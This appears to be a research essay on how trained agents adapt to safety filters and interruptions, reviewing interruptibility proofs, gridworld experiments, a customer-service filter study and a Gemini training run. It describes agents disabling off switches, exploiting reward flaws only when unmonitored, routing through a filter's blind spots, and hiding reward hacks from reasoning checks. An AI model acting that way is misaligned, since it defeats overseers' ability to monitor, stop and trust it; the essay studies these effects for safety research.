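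The Q-learning result has two conditions that matter in practice. The proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, which is impossible if the filter always blocks some of them. The training program must also record the executed action, not the one the agent proposed. Otherwise, the filter becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning adapts to it as any other algorithm would. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment, and PPO, the algorithm in the docking experiments, also requires recording the proposed action.

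### Interruptions

The idea that some algorithms ignore interventions comes from Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their example is a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The robot earns nothing for those trips, so it may learn to stay inside, although the operator never meant to discourage outdoor work.

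A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, despite being interrupted during training. A small calculation shows how an agent can fail to learn this. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5. Action b earns 0.9 and can be repeated forever, for a total of 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 1.8. Action a earns 1 each time, for a total of 2, but after the first step it puts the agent in a state where an operator may interrupt it. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, and an interrupted step earns nothing, the total for a falls to at most 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore chooses b and avoids the state where the operator could stop it.

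Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change that makes the update after an interruption use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. Interruptions must also leave the agent enough opportunities to explore, so their probability may approach 1 only gradually. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to several agents that learn at the same time.

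### What trained agents did in experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in an environment with an imperfect supervisor. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and 10% of the time it gets the other. In the simulation, it earns 0 for completing the task properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward function. In the real task, it earns 2 for completing the task properly and 3 for exploiting the flaw. Before the real task, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

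Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
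| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always chose the real task and completed every task properly would average 1.8. The evolution strategies scored higher because the supervisor's world model was based on the false assumption that the agent would behave in reality as it did in simulation. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring Q-learning agent may be preferable, because its failures make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

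Two other tests show that ignoring interventions also has a drawback. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions cannot distinguish a supervisor's intervention from damage to the agent. The designer can separate the two by recording the proposed action for some modifications and the executed action for others.

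These environments are tiny, and the convergence proofs cover only algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action. Langlois and Everitt also cite a larger experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2018), in which a reinforcement learning agent learned to defeat a filter that was a trained model.

Langlois and Everitt identify the incentives with causal diagrams. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) question this part of the argument in *Discovering Agents*. They show that researchers can draw different conclusions from the same diagram, depending on how they think its parts influence each other. Kenton and colleagues redraw the diagram for modified actions to make clear that the agent does not observe a modification before it decides. Their criticism does not affect the experiments or the proofs about which policies solve each equation.

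### How training selects for the filter's mistakes

Even an algorithm that ignores the filter can lead an agent to the places where the filter is wrong. Suppose a hospital delivery robot has 100 routes. Ninety are dry and earn 10 points a trip. The other ten are shortcuts across wet floors. They earn 12 points, but on 5% of trips the robot skids into something, which costs 20 points. On average, a shortcut therefore earns

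12 − 0.05 × 20 = 11 points.

The filter blocks every route that its map marks as wet, but the map shows only nine of the ten wet floors, which leaves 91 permitted routes. A robot choosing among them at random would collide about once in 1,820 trips. A robot trained to maximise reward takes the shortcut across the unmarked wet floor every time and collides once in 20 trips, the same rate as a trained robot with no filter.

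This can happen even if the robot has no information about the filter or its map. In this example, the dangerous routes earn more reward. The filter blocks the dangerous routes it detects, so the highest-reward route left is the one it wrongly treats as safe. If danger and reward were unrelated, the robot would end up on the unmarked wet floor only by chance. But speed, short distances and small safety margins often increase both danger and reward.

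Q-learning offers no protection, because the wet floor is part of the environment and not a change to the robot's actions. Raising the collision penalty above 40 points would work, because the shortcut would then earn less than 10 points on average and the robot would learn to avoid it. As with the sloping floor, the training environment must include the hazard that the filter's model leaves out.

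The same effect can make a filter's measured miss rate misleading. Engineers who test the filter on random actions, or on actions proposed early in training, may very rarely see its mistakes, even if the finished agent encounters one on every trip. Shields that use estimated probabilities are especially vulnerable to this effect, because training favours the most rewarding actions among those whose risk the shield underestimates.

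Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They conclude that the training process as a whole usually counts as an agent, but the finished policy usually does not because it no longer changes. The robot's preference for the unmarked floor likewise comes from the training process and does not require the robot to plan.

### Language-model agents that plan again after a refusal

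A language-model agent can respond to a filter without further training, because the refusal becomes part of the text it uses to produce its next proposal. Experiments are needed to find out what agents do in practice.

In the most detailed study, *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 2,970 episodes of simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, using two small open-weight models. One set-up had no filter. In the other two, the same model served as a planner, an actor that proposed actions and a filter that checked them. The filter had only general instructions in one of these set-ups and was also given the company's rules in the other. After a refusal, the actor received the filter's criticism and could try again. If the filter rejected three proposals in a row, the program executed the last one anyway.

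An episode counted as a success if the database was correct at the end, and as a safe success if an audit also found no rule violations, such as changing a booking before checking the customer's identity. The table gives safe successes first and unsafe successes second, as shares of all episodes.

| Model and tasks | No filter | Filter with general instructions | Filter with company rules |
|---|---|---|---|
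| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% / 22.7% | 0.7% / 24.7% | 0.0% / 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% / 21.2% | 0.0% / 20.0% | 0.6% / 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% / 28.0% | 5.3% / 20.7% | 4.7% / 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% / 2.3% | 4.4% / 1.2% | 2.9% / 2.6% |

Dantas and colleagues concluded from this study that blocked agents found other unsafe routes. The table gives little evidence that the filter drove agents to new violations. Unsafe successes were about as common with a filter as without one in three of the four rows, and less common in the other.

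With GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, the filter stopped 94.1% of unacceptable proposals, yet the audit found violations in at least 93.7% of all episodes, including those without a filter. This is likely because the filter and the audit applied different standards. Sah and colleagues note that a language model used as a filter has trouble checking where the values in a call came from. The rule about executing the last proposal explains very little of the gap, since it applied in only 28 episodes.

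Agents did sometimes respond as intended. In one airline task, the filter rejected a change to a booking because the agent had not verified the customer. The agent apologised, asked for the missing details and completed the task within the rules. But Sah and colleagues report that the agent found no safe alternative in nearly 85% of interventions. The filtered set-ups also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as unfiltered ones.

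The experiment did not train the models, so it cannot show whether agents learn to evade a filter. The unfiltered agents also had no separate planner, so the experiment cannot isolate the filter's effect. Larger models may recover from refusals much better than the two tested.

### Why tests without blocking can mislead

Ray's two systems behave identically until something blocks them, so no one can tell them apart from recordings of unfiltered agents. *What Can Be Enforced?* concludes from this that, if both systems are possible, no method that uses only unfiltered runs and the judge's scores can always determine how much blocking is needed to keep an agent safe.

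The best decision about a single call also depends on what the agent will do next. Let p be the probability that the call is unacceptable, λ the cost of letting an unacceptable call through and w the cost of blocking an acceptable one. Let Γ be the expected future cost after a block minus the expected future cost after allowing the call. Ray shows that the filter should block when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ.

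Suppose λ = 10, w = 1 and p = 0.1, so the left side is 0.1. If blocking makes no difference to what follows, Γ is 0 and the filter should block. If a refusal tends to make the agent try something worse, adding 0.5 to the expected future loss, Γ is 0.5 and the filter should allow the same call with the same score. Measuring Γ therefore requires a test in which the filter actually blocks some calls.

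Ray also calculated the best possible filters for a small artificial model in which an agent may retry after a refusal. With the risk limited to 5%, the loss from blocking acceptable calls was 0.551 for a filter that remembered the whole episode, 0.863 for one that used only the current score and the step number, and 1.137 for one with a fixed threshold. Remembering earlier refusals therefore helps when the agent reacts to them, though these numbers come from the artificial model, not a real agent.

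Ray therefore recommends that anyone testing a filter run the same tasks with and without blocking, and report whether the agent can see the filter's refusals. In his own paired runs, some attacks succeeded only with the filter on, but this does not show that the agent was trying to defeat it.

### When training penalises what a model writes

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives evidence that training can make a language model's behaviour harder to check, though the check was on written reasoning rather than actions. It describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning text.

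*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

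In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that penalising the reasoning caused the decline. Both runs were small, and the one that penalised the reasoning was not part of training any production model. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The result resembles the adversarial policy incentive because training changed how the behaviour appeared to a check without removing it. But no filter blocked any action in this run, and a filter that examines only the proposed tool call would reach the same decision whether or not the agent had mentioned a shortcut. The finding matters more for filters that read what the agent writes, such as the judge in Codex.

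### What remains conjecture

None of these experiments trained a language-model agent behind an action filter and then measured whether it learned to make unacceptable calls that the filter passes. There are reasons to expect agents to learn this. Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* reports that such methods are not safely interruptible in their usual form, though a simple modification sometimes helps. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such algorithms can be fixed easily. If a judge's refusals lower the reward, training should favour whatever the judge accepts, including unacceptable calls it accepts by mistake.

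Training might also mainly teach agents to follow the rules. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on how often the judge is wrong and how much reward agents can gain from its mistakes. Developers could measure this by having people or a second judge check the calls that the first judge allowed, without using the results in training. If training reduces the number of refusals but not the violations found in this second check, the agent has adapted to the judge rather than to the rules.

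A capable agent might also recognise a filter and deliberately plan around it without having been trained against it, but this is even more speculative. In the simulation experiment, evolution strategies produced behaviour that looks like such a plan, because the policy behaved well under test and, in reality, exploited the flaw. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates until it has the opportunity to do otherwise. But a search that kept whichever random changes raised the reward was enough to produce this behaviour, so the behaviour alone is not evidence of intent.
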